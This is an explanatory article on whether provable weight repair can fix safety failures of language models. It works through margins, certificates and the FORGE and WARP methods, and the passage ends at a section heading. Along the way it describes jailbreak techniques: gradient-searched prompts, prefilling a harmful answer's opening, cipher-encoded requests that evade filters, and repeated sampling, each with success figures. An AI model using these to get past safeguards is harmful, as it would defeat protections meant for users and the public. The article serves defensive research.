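# Whether guaranteed repair could fix safety failures of deployed language models

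## What is a guaranteed repair, and which safety failures would it have to fix?

Guaranteed repair corrects a trained neural network by changing its weights, the numbers set during training, so that a precisely stated condition provably holds. Computer scientists call it "provable repair" and developed it on networks that label images or advise aircraft. In 2026 a group at National Chengchi University in Taipei extended it to language models that generate text. A developer might therefore be able to patch a safety failure in a deployed model and prove that the patch works.

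The usual ways of handling a failure found after release come with no proof that it is fixed. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three: retrain the model from scratch, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) and risk disturbing behaviour that was fine, or live with the defect.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. The output layer, the last weight matrix in the model (`lm_head` in the code), turns that hidden state into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one row per token, and multiplying it by the hidden state gives all the logits at once (*FlashHead*, 2026).

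*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a toy case. The prompt is "The dog chased", and the vocabulary has three words, with logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The softmax formula converts these into probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 10%. Under greedy decoding, the model picks the token with the highest logit, here "cat". Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. The model appends the chosen token to the text, computes a new hidden state and picks again, until it reaches a stop token or a length limit.

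The margin is the difference between two logits, and the conditions in guaranteed repairs are usually stated as margins. "Cat" has a margin of 1.0 over "ball". Greedy decoding will never choose "ball" over "cat" as long as that margin is positive. Under sampling, a margin of 1.0 makes "cat" only about 2.7 times as likely as "ball", so "ball" still turns up in roughly a quarter of the draws. A proof that a safe token outranks a harmful one therefore guarantees that greedy decoding won't pick the harmful token, but under sampling it shows only that the harmful token is less likely than the safe one.

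### The failures at issue

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its training taught it to refuse. Some attackers write jailbreaks by hand, and others use a program that searches for them with the model's gradients, the same signals used to train it. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against gradient-based attacks on Llama-3, an openly released model from Meta. The attacks succeeded 84.2% of the time without the defence and 1.2% of the time with it.

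In a missed refusal, the model answers an undisguised request that its developer wanted it to decline. For example, a user asks how to secretly read a partner's private messages, and the model explains how. If the user or a tester reports the exchange, the developer has the exact prompt that led to the failure, which is the best starting point for a repair.

Language models sometimes produce harmful text that the prompt did not ask for. Hsu and colleagues studied prompts that describe people's gender or sex and request nothing offensive. They ran five models, from GPT-2 up to models of about three billion weights, and used an automatic classifier to score each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. Average scores for the unrepaired models were between 0.11 and 0.15 and differed between demographic groups. The models behave normally on the vast majority of inputs, so the failures are easy to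 overlook and hard to list.

Repairing a failure depends heavily on who chooses the inputs that cause it. When a missed refusal is reported, the developer can list them. In a jailbreak, the attacker chooses the next prompt after the patch is released. When harm appears unprompted, nobody has the full list of triggers.

### What the guarantee is a guarantee of

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) poses the general problem of taking a network and a specification and constructing a new network that satisfies the specification. In one of its motivating examples, an image classifier labels a photograph of a fox squirrel "sea lion" with 99% confidence. The owner notices the error after deployment and wants to correct it without weeks of retraining, and may no longer have the original training data.

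The specification is the exact condition that the repair must satisfy. It defines which inputs are covered and what must be true of the output for each. Sotoudeh and Thakur write the output part as linear inequalities, which can express requirements such as "the score for fox squirrel exceeds every other score". The input part is either a finite list of points or a whole region.

An example network in the same paper takes one number and returns another, mapping 0.5 to −0.5 and 1.5 to −1. The specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 for the input 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 for the input 1.5. The smallest change to the chosen layer that meets these requirements moves the outputs to exactly −0.8 and −0.2, so the repair succeeds. But the specification doesn't cover the inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. Applying the paper's formulas to the input 0.9 shows that the same weight change moves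 its output from −0.9 to −1.44, outside both permitted intervals.

A repair for a region covers every input in that region. For example, its specification might require the output to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. Although this range contains infinitely many inputs, Sotoudeh and Thakur can prove such statements for networks built from piecewise-linear parts.

The faulty inputs that a repair must correct form the repair set. A developer also wants the model to behave as before on other inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur pursue this by making the smallest weight change that satisfies the specification. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the Taipei group about models that sort texts into categories, adds a preservation set, which it calls the "remain set". This is a list of inputs on which the old answer must keep a minimum margin over its closest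 alternative. Inputs in neither set have no such protection.

The certificate is a checkable proof or calculation showing that the repaired model meets its specification. The certified region is the set of inputs for which the certificate holds. Some certificates come with a certified radius, which is how far an input, or the model's internal representation of it, can shift before the certificate stops applying.

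### Repair, verification and testing

Verification checks whether a network meets a specification, without changing its weights. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) describes repair as the next step after faulty behaviour is found. In the aircraft case, verification researchers first showed that one collision-avoidance network violates a safety property, and Sotoudeh and Thakur then repaired it on parts of its input space.

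Testing runs the network on a sample of inputs and proves nothing about the others. Even a large sample can turn up very few errors. Sotoudeh and Thakur took ten flat slices through the aircraft network's input space that were known to contain violations. Their proof needed more than 150,000 points, and a random sample of the same size from those slices contained three errors. A tester who sampled fewer points could easily have found none.

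For a finite list of inputs, though, testing can serve as proof. If the specification names 500 prompts and decoding is greedy, running all 500 and checking the outputs is enough to establish the guarantee. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* counts ordinary fine-tuning as provable repair if it continues until the model gets every image in the repair set right. A mathematical solver can still find the smallest change that repairs such a list, and some solvers can prove that no suitable change to a given layer exists. But the proof covers inputs that nobody has run only when the specification covers whole regions of inputs.

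Some defences that work on the prompt are also called "guaranteed". Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, scramble the incoming prompt, restore it to a normal form and bound the probability that the defence succeeds. This may well be useful, but the guarantee covers a procedure wrapped around the model and holds with a stated probability, whereas a guaranteed repair alters the model itself.

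### How to judge a repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur set four aims for a repair, and later papers have kept them:

- **Efficacy:** the fix always holds on its specification.
- **Locality:** the network keeps its old behaviour on dissimilar inputs. Researchers measure the loss as "drawdown", the fall in accuracy on such inputs.
- **Generalization:** the fix carries over to similar inputs that the specification did not include.
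- **Efficiency:** the computation is affordable.

One of their experiments gives figures for all four. A classifier of handwritten digits was right 96.5% of the time on clean images and only about 20% of the time on images with artificial fog. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote a specification of 100 lines, each running from a clean image through gradually thicker fog to the fully foggy version, and required the correct digit at every point along each line. Repairing the last layer took 18.4 seconds and made the classifier correct at all of these infinitely many points. Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 65.5% on foggy images outside the repair set and fell by 5.9 percentage points on clean images. Repairing the second-to-last layer instead reduced the loss on clean images to 2.4 points, but the repair generalized slightly less and took almost eleven minutes.

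Only the result on the 100 lines came with a proof. The 65.5% and the damage to clean images are ordinary test results. The solver does guarantee that the weight change is the smallest available in that layer, but a small weight change gives only indirect assurance about behaviour. When a repair is called "provable", the proof normally covers only one of the four aims, efficacy, plus whatever the preservation set spells out.

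A guarantee of efficacy also applies only when the method returns a repair. Nawas and colleagues describe their method as sound but not complete, meaning that any network it returns classifies the whole repair set correctly, but it may not return one. In their experiments it handled 2,000 images in 1,423 seconds, with a drawdown of 0.12%.

### From classifiers to language models

Language models differ greatly from these networks, and not only in size. The image classifier in the fox squirrel example has 727,626 weights, and the aircraft network has 13,350. The largest models in *FORGE* have around three billion, which is still small compared with commercial systems.

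The inputs also differ in kind. The aircraft network reads five numbers describing an encounter with another plane and chooses one of five advisories. A rule such as "never turn towards an attacker within a certain distance" translates quite directly into a region of inputs and a ban on certain outputs. Prompts have no such coordinates. There is usually no prompt halfway between two others, in the way that a half-foggy picture lies between a clear one and a foggy one.

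A language model's output also makes repair harder to guarantee. A specification can name the correct label for a photograph of a squirrel, but Hsu and colleagues point out in *FORGE* that generated text has no unique correct answer, since the model chooses from its whole vocabulary and many continuations would be acceptable. Each token the model picks also changes the hidden state from which it picks the next one, so a proof about one choice does not cover the rest of the reply.

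### Three readings of "fix with certainty"

Given all this, a developer who promises to fix a failure with certainty could mean any of three things.

The most modest guarantee is that the repair fixes one particular prompt. The specification gives the prompt's exact text, and the certificate covers what the model does at stated points in its reply. Adding a comma to the prompt changes the hidden state, so the certificate may no longer apply. This guarantee could still be useful when someone has reported a prompt that the model should have refused, particularly if the repair happens to generalize.

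A developer might instead claim that the repair fixes a family of prompts. The specification then needs a rule for which prompts belong to the family, and the proof has to cover all of them, including those nobody has written yet. The defence by Cheng and colleagues has a certificate of this kind, which covers all variants of an input within a provable radius, though it does not come from a repair. Fixing jailbreaks requires at least this kind of guarantee, because an attacker who finds one wording blocked will try another. Even a correct proof may not cover the wordings that attackers actually use, because the rule may leave them out.

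Most people would take "fixed" to mean that the model can never produce the behaviour in any reply to any prompt. Proving this requires an exact definition of the behaviour. Proofs for separate families do not prove this unless the families together cover every possible prompt. The aircraft network has only five inputs, and after the repair it provably satisfied the safety property on all ten slices. But when Sotoudeh and Thakur tested it on 5,466 known violations from outside the repair set, it still gave the wrong advisory on 290 of them.

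## How is a text-generating model repaired with a guarantee?

Existing repair methods correct a reply one token at a time. Researchers find the point where the model picked a harmful token, choose an acceptable token to replace it, and compute the smallest weight change that makes the model pick that token instead. If the model is small enough, they can work out the whole calculation on paper.

### A repair worked by hand

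Suppose the hidden state after some prompt is just two numbers, h = (1, 2). In the output layer, the safe token's row is (0.5, 0.2) and the harmful token's row is (1.0, 0.2). Multiplying each row by the hidden state gives the logits:

- safe token: 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9
- harmful token: 1.0 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4

Greedy decoding picks the harmful token. The safe token's margin is −0.5, and the developer wants it to be at least 0.1, so the repair must raise it by at least 0.6.

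Many weight changes would do this. The smallest, measured by the sum of the squared changes, moves both rows along the direction of h, because movement perpendicular to h makes the change bigger without affecting these two logits. It splits the change equally, raising the safe logit by 0.3 and lowering the harmful one by 0.3. The dot product of h with itself is 1 + 4 = 5, so each row must move by 0.3/5 times h, which is (0.06, 0.12). Adding this to the safe row gives (0.56, 0.32), and subtracting it from the harmful row gives (0.94, 0.08). The new logits are 1.2 and 1.1, so the margin is exactly 0.1. This arithmetic is the certificate, and anyone with the two rows and the hidden state can redo it.

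The model also uses the same two rows to score tokens for every other prompt. If a user rephrases the request and the hidden state becomes (2, 1), the repair raises the margin only from −1.0 to −0.52, so the model still picks the harmful token. For another input, with hidden state (−0.5, −1.5), the repair lowers the margin from +0.25 to −0.17, so the model now picks the harmful token on an input it used to handle correctly.

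The developer can prevent this by adding a preservation constraint, such as requiring the margin at (−0.5, −1.5) to stay at least 0.1. The smallest change that meets both conditions adds (0.6, −0.15) to the safe row and subtracts it from the harmful row. This change is more than four times as large as the original. The table gives the safe token's margin under each version.

| Hidden state | Before repair | Smallest repair | Repair with the preservation constraint |
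|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the reported prompt | −0.50 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| (2, 1), a rephrasing | −1.00 | −0.52 | +1.10 |
| (−0.5, −1.5), the protected input | +0.25 | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| (−1, 0), an unlisted input | +0.50 | +0.38 | −0.70 |

The constrained repair happens to fix the rephrased prompt, which was not on the list of conditions. It also breaks the unlisted input (−1, 0), which the smaller repair had left correct. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, so a solver has far more freedom to satisfy many conditions at once, but the proof still covers only the listed conditions.

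This is a quadratic program, a problem of minimising a sum of squares subject to linear inequalities. Sotoudeh and Thakur had earlier reduced the repair of one layer on listed points to a linear program, a similar problem that uses a different measure of the size of the change. Solvers for both are fast and reliable.

### Repairing a text classifier

In *WARP* (April 2026), Hsu and colleagues applied a quadratic program to BERT and DistilBERT, two models that assign labels to texts. The tasks were to judge whether a review is positive or negative (SST-2) and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). Each repair set contained 47 to 108 texts from a collection of adversarial examples, which are texts altered to make models mislabel them.

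The final layer of these classifiers has only two rows, one per label, or 1,536 weights. That leaves little freedom to correct a hundred texts without disturbing others. Hsu and colleagues therefore repaired the layer just before it, a 768-by-768 matrix with nearly 590,000 weights. To keep the program small, they restricted each change to a "rank-2" form, which combines two fixed patterns taken from the layer's existing weights.

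Repairing the layer before the final one makes the effect of a weight change harder to estimate, because the repaired layer's output passes through an activation function, a fixed curve applied to each number, before it reaches the final layer. DistilBERT uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one number entering ReLU is −0.2, so the output is 0. The curve is flat at that point, so an estimate based on its slope shows no effect from a weight change. But if the change raises the number by 0.5, to 0.3, the actual output is 0.3.

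The margin is therefore no longer a linear function of the weights, and a quadratic program allows only linear conditions. Hsu and colleagues replace the true margin with a linear estimate around the current weights, solve the program, apply the change, and then repeat with a new estimate. The solver may miss a repair condition in any one round, at a penalty, but the procedure counts as finished only when every text in the repair set has a true margin of at least 1.0. This took four to six rounds and less than 80 seconds in each of the four settings.

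The method comes with three certificates. One states that every repair input has a margin of at least 1.0, and another that every preservation input keeps a margin of at least 0.3. The last gives each repaired input a certified radius. Hsu and colleagues then checked all three on the repaired networks:

| Check | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, RTE | BERT, RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
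| Repair inputs that met their margin | 108 of 108 | 105 of 105 | 47 of 47 | 50 of 50 |
| Preservation inputs that met their margin | 798 of 800 | 786 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Median certified radius | 0.211 | 0.016 | 0.305 | 0.028 |
| Random shift that first changed the label (median, in radii) | 25 | 400 | 25 | 250 |

The repair certificate held in every case because the procedure measures the true margins and, under its stopping rule, succeeds only if they all pass. The proof is therefore one sentence long.

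The preservation certificate relies on the straight-line estimate, which was slightly off in 16 of the 1,600 SST-2 cases. The model still labelled those 16 inputs correctly, with margins just below 0.3. The failure is small, but it means the preservation theorem is conditional on the estimate being accurate, so the actual evidence for preservation is the check that Hsu and colleagues ran afterwards.

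The preservation set protects the answers of a model that was adjusted before the repair. Hsu and colleagues first fine-tuned the target layer and the final layer on eight examples, for up to 30 steps, because in some models no small change to the target layer moves the margin much. They kept the version in which weight changes had the strongest effect. The original DistilBERT got 98.1% of the SST-2 preservation inputs right and the adjusted one got all of them right, so about 15 of the 800 protected answers differ from those of the model that a developer would have released.

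One experiment shows how much a repair can depend on the preservation set. When Hsu and colleagues repaired DistilBERT on SST-2 without one, its accuracy on 2,000 ordinary reviews fell to 0.8%. Since there are only two labels, the repaired model was giving the opposite answer almost every time. On altered texts from outside the repair set, accuracy rose from 20.9% for the adjusted model before the repair to 79.5%, but simply reversing all the adjusted model's answers would have scored 79.1%. The method fixed the repair set as promised, apparently by reversing the classifier's answers. With 800 preservation inputs, accuracy on ordinary reviews was 91.4%, and with 2,400 it was 95.8%.

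The certified radius applies to the input of the repaired layer, not to the text. To compute it, Hsu and colleagues divide the margin by twice L, where L is an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of shift in that input. They get L by multiplying the maximum factors by which the repaired layer and the final layer can stretch a vector. With a margin of 1.2 and an L of 3, for example, the radius is 0.2. BERT's repaired layer has larger weights than DistilBERT's. This makes L larger and BERT's radii much smaller.

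The limit is calculated for the worst case at both layers, so the radius is conservative. Hsu and colleagues tested 1,000 random shifts at each of a series of increasing distances and found no changed label inside any certified radius. The median distance at which a label first changed was 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. They conclude that the true robustness is well above the certified level. That may overstate the robustness, because a random shift in 768 dimensions hardly ever points in the most damaging direction. Somebody who chose the direction deliberately could probably change the label with a much smaller shift.

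### From one label to a whole reply

Generated text has no single correct answer to aim for, so most of *FORGE* (Hsu et al., October 2026) is about a loop that turns a bad reply into conditions a solver can use.

Suppose a tester prompts a model with "My new neighbour is a retired nurse, and she is" and the model continues "also a complete idiot". For simplicity, each word here is one token.

1. **Find where the toxicity starts.** The program generates the continuation by greedy decoding and runs a toxicity classifier on each successively longer piece of it. The first piece to score above 0.1 marks the onset. In the example this happens at "idiot".

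2. **Find the responsible token.** The onset is not always the culprit, since a harmless word can complete an insult that began earlier. The program looks at the five most recent tokens, deletes each in turn and rescores the text. The token whose removal lowers the score the most marks the repair position.

3. **Sort the alternatives.** The program takes the 30 tokens with the highest logits at that position, substitutes each one and scores the result. Tokens that leave the score above 0.1 go into a toxic group, and the rest are acceptable. "Moron" would presumably join "idiot" in the toxic group, while "stranger" and "mystery" would be acceptable. The acceptable token with the highest logit becomes the target, which *FORGE* calls the "floor" token. The top few toxic tokens become the ones to suppress.

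4. **Solve for the weight change.** A quadratic program looks for the smallest change to the output layer that puts the floor token at least 0.1 above each suppressed token, while also meeting the preservation constraints.

5. **Try it out.** The program regenerates the whole continuation with the changed weights. If the toxicity score has risen by more than 0.02, it undoes the change, adds the offending token to a list of tokens to suppress and tries again. Otherwise it commits the change.

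6. **Move on.** The scan resumes after the repaired position. It stops when no piece of the continuation scores above 0.1, or when the prompt has used up its limit of 15 repairs, its time or its allowance of weight change.

Step 5 includes a trial because the quadratic program covers only one position. After writing "stranger" instead of "idiot", the model might still write something worse.

Step 4 uses three kinds of preservation constraints. Local constraints protect positions the program has already repaired in the same reply. Global constraints protect the model's choices on 50 neutral prompts about subjects such as weather, science and geography. Cross-sample constraints protect positions repaired in earlier prompts, so that fixing the ninth prompt doesn't undo the repair of the first. In all three cases, the top token must stay at least 0.1 ahead of the tokens competing with it.

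The global constraints can, in principle, preserve a whole continuation word for word under greedy decoding. If the top token at the first position still scores higher than every other token after the repair, the model writes the same token as before. It then computes the same hidden state for the next position, where the next constraint applies, and this repeats to the end of the text.

### Why the constraints are exact

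Step 4 uses the calculation from the worked example on a larger scale. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and hidden states of 768 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, so its output layer has about 38.6 million weights. Hsu and colleagues require each change to combine four fixed patterns across the vocabulary, taken from the output layer itself, so the solver has 4 × 768 = 3,072 unknowns rather than one for each weight.

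The output layer produces the logits with no activation function after it, so once the hidden state is fixed, the margin is exactly linear in the weights, as in the two-number example. The quadratic program can therefore use the true margin, whereas the *WARP* program had to use an estimate. If the solver returns an answer, that one solve is enough to make the conditions hold at that position, up to numerical rounding. *FORGE* repeats its loop only because a reply may contain several bad positions.

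The original reason for avoiding the last layer also no longer applies, because a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens provides far more than two rows to adjust. Hsu and colleagues report that the solver found an answer for every repair they attempted. This is plausible because each program had thousands of unknowns and only several hundred constraints. They were less successful with classifiers in *WARP*, where the repair of BERT on RTE had no solution when they restricted the change to a single pattern.

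As a side effect of using fixed patterns, the repair in *FORGE* moves almost every row at least a little, so tokens that appear in none of the constraints can change places too. The repair in the worked example moved only two rows and left every other token alone.

### What happened on five models

Hsu and colleagues repaired GPT-2, the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, and the 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5. They describe the process in detail only for GPT-2. Of its 42 training prompts, 9 needed a repair, and the model's replies to the other 33 were already below the toxicity threshold. The nine repairs took 17 solves, and the program kept 16 of the resulting changes and rolled back one. After the repairs, no piece of the model's continuation of any of the nine prompts was above the threshold.

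These figures are encouraging for a first attempt, but small. The margin proofs for GPT-2's harmful tokens cover about 16 positions in nine replies. According to the paper's appendix, 36 to 40 prompts per model took part in repair, which is hard to reconcile with the nine. That may be the number of prompts that passed an earlier screening, which used a lower threshold of 0.05. The difference matters because Hsu and colleagues limit their guarantees to the samples that "participate in repair".

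Average toxicity on 1,886 other prompts also fell, by between 71% and 90% depending on the model. No certificate covers any of those prompts.

### What the certificates promise

*FORGE* has three certificates, and each promises somewhat less than a quick reading suggests.

The broadest certificate limits the toxicity score of the whole continuation to at most 0.02 above its previous value after each committed change. This follows from step 5, where the program undoes any change that fails the test. The certificate limits how much each step can raise toxicity, but it does not guarantee an improvement. Over 15 steps the permitted increases add up to 0.30, so a continuation that started at 0.05 could reach 0.35, above the toxicity threshold of 0.1, with a valid certificate at every step. This did not happen on GPT-2, where every repaired prompt ended below the threshold, but that result comes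 from the final scan and the certificate alone would not have ensured it.

The suppression certificate proves that, at each repaired position, the floor token beats every suppressed token by a margin of at least 0.1. The suppressed tokens are only the top few toxic ones among the 30 that the program examined. If five toxic tokens outrank the best acceptable one and the program suppresses three, greedy decoding can pick the fourth even though the certificate is valid. The trial in step 5 might miss this, because it rejects only changes that raise the score by more than 0.02. The problem should show up when the scan resumes, but by then the developer is relying on a test again.

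The preservation certificate has a similar gap. For a position that the program repaired earlier, the constraint only keeps the top token ahead of its runner-up. Almost all the rows move, so a token that used to be third could overtake both. For the neutral prompts, Hsu and colleagues describe a comparison with all the other candidates, which would close the gap, but the certificate's formula includes only one competitor. The word-for-word argument above works only if the constraints cover every token that could win.

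Each certificate also describes the weights immediately after a particular solve, and later repairs change those weights. The cross-sample constraints should keep earlier repairs in place, but the program regenerates only the reply it is currently repairing, so it doesn't retest prompts that passed earlier. A developer could do so with little compute by running every repaired prompt once more on the final weights. For nine prompts and greedy decoding, that test would show conclusively whether the earlier repairs still hold.

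Only one version of *FORGE* includes the margin proofs. Hsu and colleagues also tried a different editing method, which changes weights deeper in the model. This version goes through the same trial step and has the 0.02 guarantee, but no certified margins.

### When the input and output layers share weights

The exact results in *FORGE* hold only if the hidden state stays fixed while the output layer changes. Whether it stays fixed depends on how the model stores its weights.

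Besides its output layer, a language model needs an input matrix, or embedding, which turns each token of the prompt into a vector. Because the two matrices have the same shape, many developers save space by using one for both jobs, which they call "weight tying". Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) note in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that GPT-2 uses weight tying, but that separate matrices are now more common in models with several billion weights.

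If the input embeddings and output layer are tied, changing the output layer also changes how the model reads its prompt. In the worked example, the repair moved the safe token's row from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.56, 0.32). With tied weights, the model also uses that row as the token's input vector. If the token appears in the prompt, the hidden state would no longer be exactly (1, 2), the value assumed in the proof. The repaired margin is only 0.1, and a shift of about 10% in the hidden state, in the worst direction, would reduce it to zero.

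All five models in *FORGE* have tied weights by default. Hugging Face lists this as the standard setting for GPT-2. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, lists the same default for both Llama models (*llama3_2_1b* and *llama3_2_3b*) and for the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 3B (*qwen2_5_1_5b_base*). Qwen, which develops the Qwen models, also lists tied embeddings as a feature of the 3B version.

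*FORGE* does not mention tying. If Hsu and colleagues gave the output layer its own copy of the matrix before editing it, the hidden states stay fixed and the margin proofs remain valid. If they edited the shared matrix, they certified margins for hidden states that the repaired model no longer computes. The effect might not be negligible, because their repairs changed the output layer by between 2% and 9% of its overall size, and with tied weights the input vectors would change by the same proportion.

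The toxicity results hold either way, because Hsu and colleagues measured them by running the repaired models. The 0.02 guarantee also holds, since it is based on regenerated text. The suppression and preservation certificates are in doubt, because *FORGE* only infers them from the solver always finding an answer. Unlike *WARP*, it does not report margins recomputed on the finished model.

The problem is easy to avoid by keeping the input embeddings fixed and editing a separate copy of the matrix for the output layer. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026), which certifies a different kind of change to the output layer of a 1.7-billion-weight model, states that they stay fixed during the edit. By Qwen's figures, the shared matrix in the 3B model has about 0.32 billion of its 3.09 billion weights, so the copy would make the model roughly 10% larger. The developer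 could then recompute the hidden state at every repaired and protected position and check each margin directly.

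## Can "refuse harmful requests" be written as a condition that can be proved?

A solver can't do anything with a policy such as "refuse harmful requests" until somebody translates it into a condition that a program can check. There are at least five candidates, and they get harder to prove as they get closer to what the policy means:

- a banned string never appears in the reply
- the reply begins with a refusal
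- a safe token outranks a list of harmful ones
- a harm classifier scores the whole reply below a threshold
- no reply helps a reader do harm

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic conditions on the text itself, such as containing no slur from a given list, from semantic conditions on its meaning, such as giving no instructions for illegal activity. A program can check a syntactic condition by searching for a pattern, but there is no known equivalent for semantic conditions.

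### A banned string never appears

Suppose a developer wants the model never to write a particular token, such as a slur. Under greedy decoding, a simple repair guarantees this for every prompt. The developer replaces the token's row in the output layer with the average of two other tokens' rows. Its logit is then always the average of their logits, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Greedy decoding will therefore never pick the banned token, as long as ties go to one of the others. The proof holds for any hidden state, so it also works for models with tied weights.

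This guarantee does not hold when the model samples. In a vocabulary of three tokens, if the banned token has a logit of 1.5 and the other two have 2.0 and 1.0, the model would draw the banned token 31% of the time. A developer who samples would do better to remove the token from the candidates before each draw. That works on a hosted service, but *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who downloads the weights can remove such a filter.

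The bigger problem is that the condition covers so little. The model can spell the same word with other tokens, misspell it or translate it. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who sends a request with every letter shifted three places along the alphabet and asks for the answer in a similar code. The reply matches no banned pattern, and the user can decode it in seconds.

### The reply begins with a refusal

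Refusals tend to open with the same few words, so one could try to prove that a model's response to a harmful request will begin with them. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older openly released chat model from Meta. The model began its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

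The opening also strongly influences the rest of the reply. Qi and colleagues took the base version of the same model, which had no safety training, and forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A developer could write this opening as a short series of margin conditions, with "I" outranking every other first token, "apologize" outranking every other second token, and so on. The solver can then guarantee that exact opening for a listed prompt under greedy decoding.

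But the guarantee covers only the opening of the answer. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0, but gives the rest of the answer a probability of 1 once that token is in place. The probability of the whole answer is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model looks perfectly safe. However, if anything puts the first token there, the model completes the answer every time.

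Real models show a similar but less extreme pattern. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions on harmful answers and found that safety training had changed the predictions for the first few tokens far more than for later ones. They attribute this to the training data, since people who write example refusals don't write answers that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal, so the model never learns to recover.

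An attacker can exploit this by writing the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Anyone who runs an open model can do it, and some commercial services have offered it as a feature. The model can also skip the refusal by chance during sampling.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer up to 100 tokens in, mixed with ordinary instructions. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table gives the success rates of several attacks before and after this fine-tuning.

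| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Later work has extended safety training deeper into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training schedule with a standard method on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. None of these results comes with a proof, but they suggest that a better specification would require a refusal after partial harmful answers as well as at the start. With 256 answers and 100 cut-off points in each, it would contain 25,600 conditions, compared with several hundred in each *FORGE* program, and would still cover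 only the partial answers it lists.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests a way to cover more than a list. It inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the hidden state there. A simple linear test on that hidden state separates harmful answers from harmless ones well, and does so better further into the answer. The hidden states that the test classifies as harmful form a region, so a developer could in principle require the model to rank a refusal token highest throughout that region. The linear test would then define what counts as harmful, so any errors in the test would carry over to the guarantee.

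### A safe token outranks listed harmful ones

Hsu and colleagues prove this condition in *FORGE*, with a required margin of 0.1. Any positive margin is enough under greedy decoding, but its size matters a great deal under sampling.

At temperature 1, a token with a logit margin of m over an unwanted token is e^m times as likely, so the unwanted token still has 1/(1 + e^m) of their combined probability.

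| Margin | Unwanted token's share |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 0.67% |
| 10 | 0.0045% |
| 20.7 | about one in a billion |

So a certified margin of 0.1 leaves the two tokens almost equally likely. If the wanted token is "stranger" and the unwanted one is "idiot", the model will output "idiot" in nearly half of the cases where it outputs one of the two.

A realistic specification must also cover many unwanted tokens at once. Suppose there are 1,000 and the developer wants their combined probability at one position to stay below one in a million. If the safe token's logit exceeds each of theirs by at least m, each has a probability below e^(−m), and their combined probability is below 1,000 × e^(−m). A margin of ln(10^9), about 20.7, is therefore enough.

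That figure applies to one position. Over a reply of 500 tokens, a chance of one in a million at each position can add up to one in 2,000. Keeping the whole reply below one in a million requires a margin of ln(5 × 10^11), about 26.9, at every position. The hidden states at those positions are also not fixed in advance, because they depend on which tokens the model has already drawn. With two plausible tokens at each step, there are about a million possible beginnings after 20 tokens, and the margin has to hold after every one of them.

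Raising the temperature can also weaken the guarantee. The logits are divided by the temperature before softmax is applied, so a temperature of 2 reduces a margin of 20.7 to about 10.4. The limit on the total probability of the 1,000 unwanted tokens then rises from one in a million to about 3%. If users can change the temperature, the specification has to state the highest value for which it holds.

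Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^500). If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, that falls to about 0.05%. A failure rate that looks fine in a test of a few hundred replies may therefore be far too high for a model that anyone can query repeatedly.

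Larger margins require larger weight changes, though. The repair worked by hand earlier had to raise the safe token's margin by 0.6. Reaching a margin of 20.7 would mean raising it by 21.2, and the smallest weight change that does this would be about 35 times as large. The side effects grow in proportion. The unlisted input (−1, 0) kept a margin of +0.38 after the small repair, but the large one would reduce it to about −3.7, so greedy decoding would pick the harmful token. A real model has far more room to avoid such side effects, but the *FORGE* results, with margins of 0.1, don't show whether margins 200 times as large are practical.

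Even a very large margin constrains only the tokens on the list. A reply can be harmful without containing any token that looks harmful on its own. For example, instructions for breaking into a house could consist entirely of everyday words.

### A classifier scores the whole reply below a threshold

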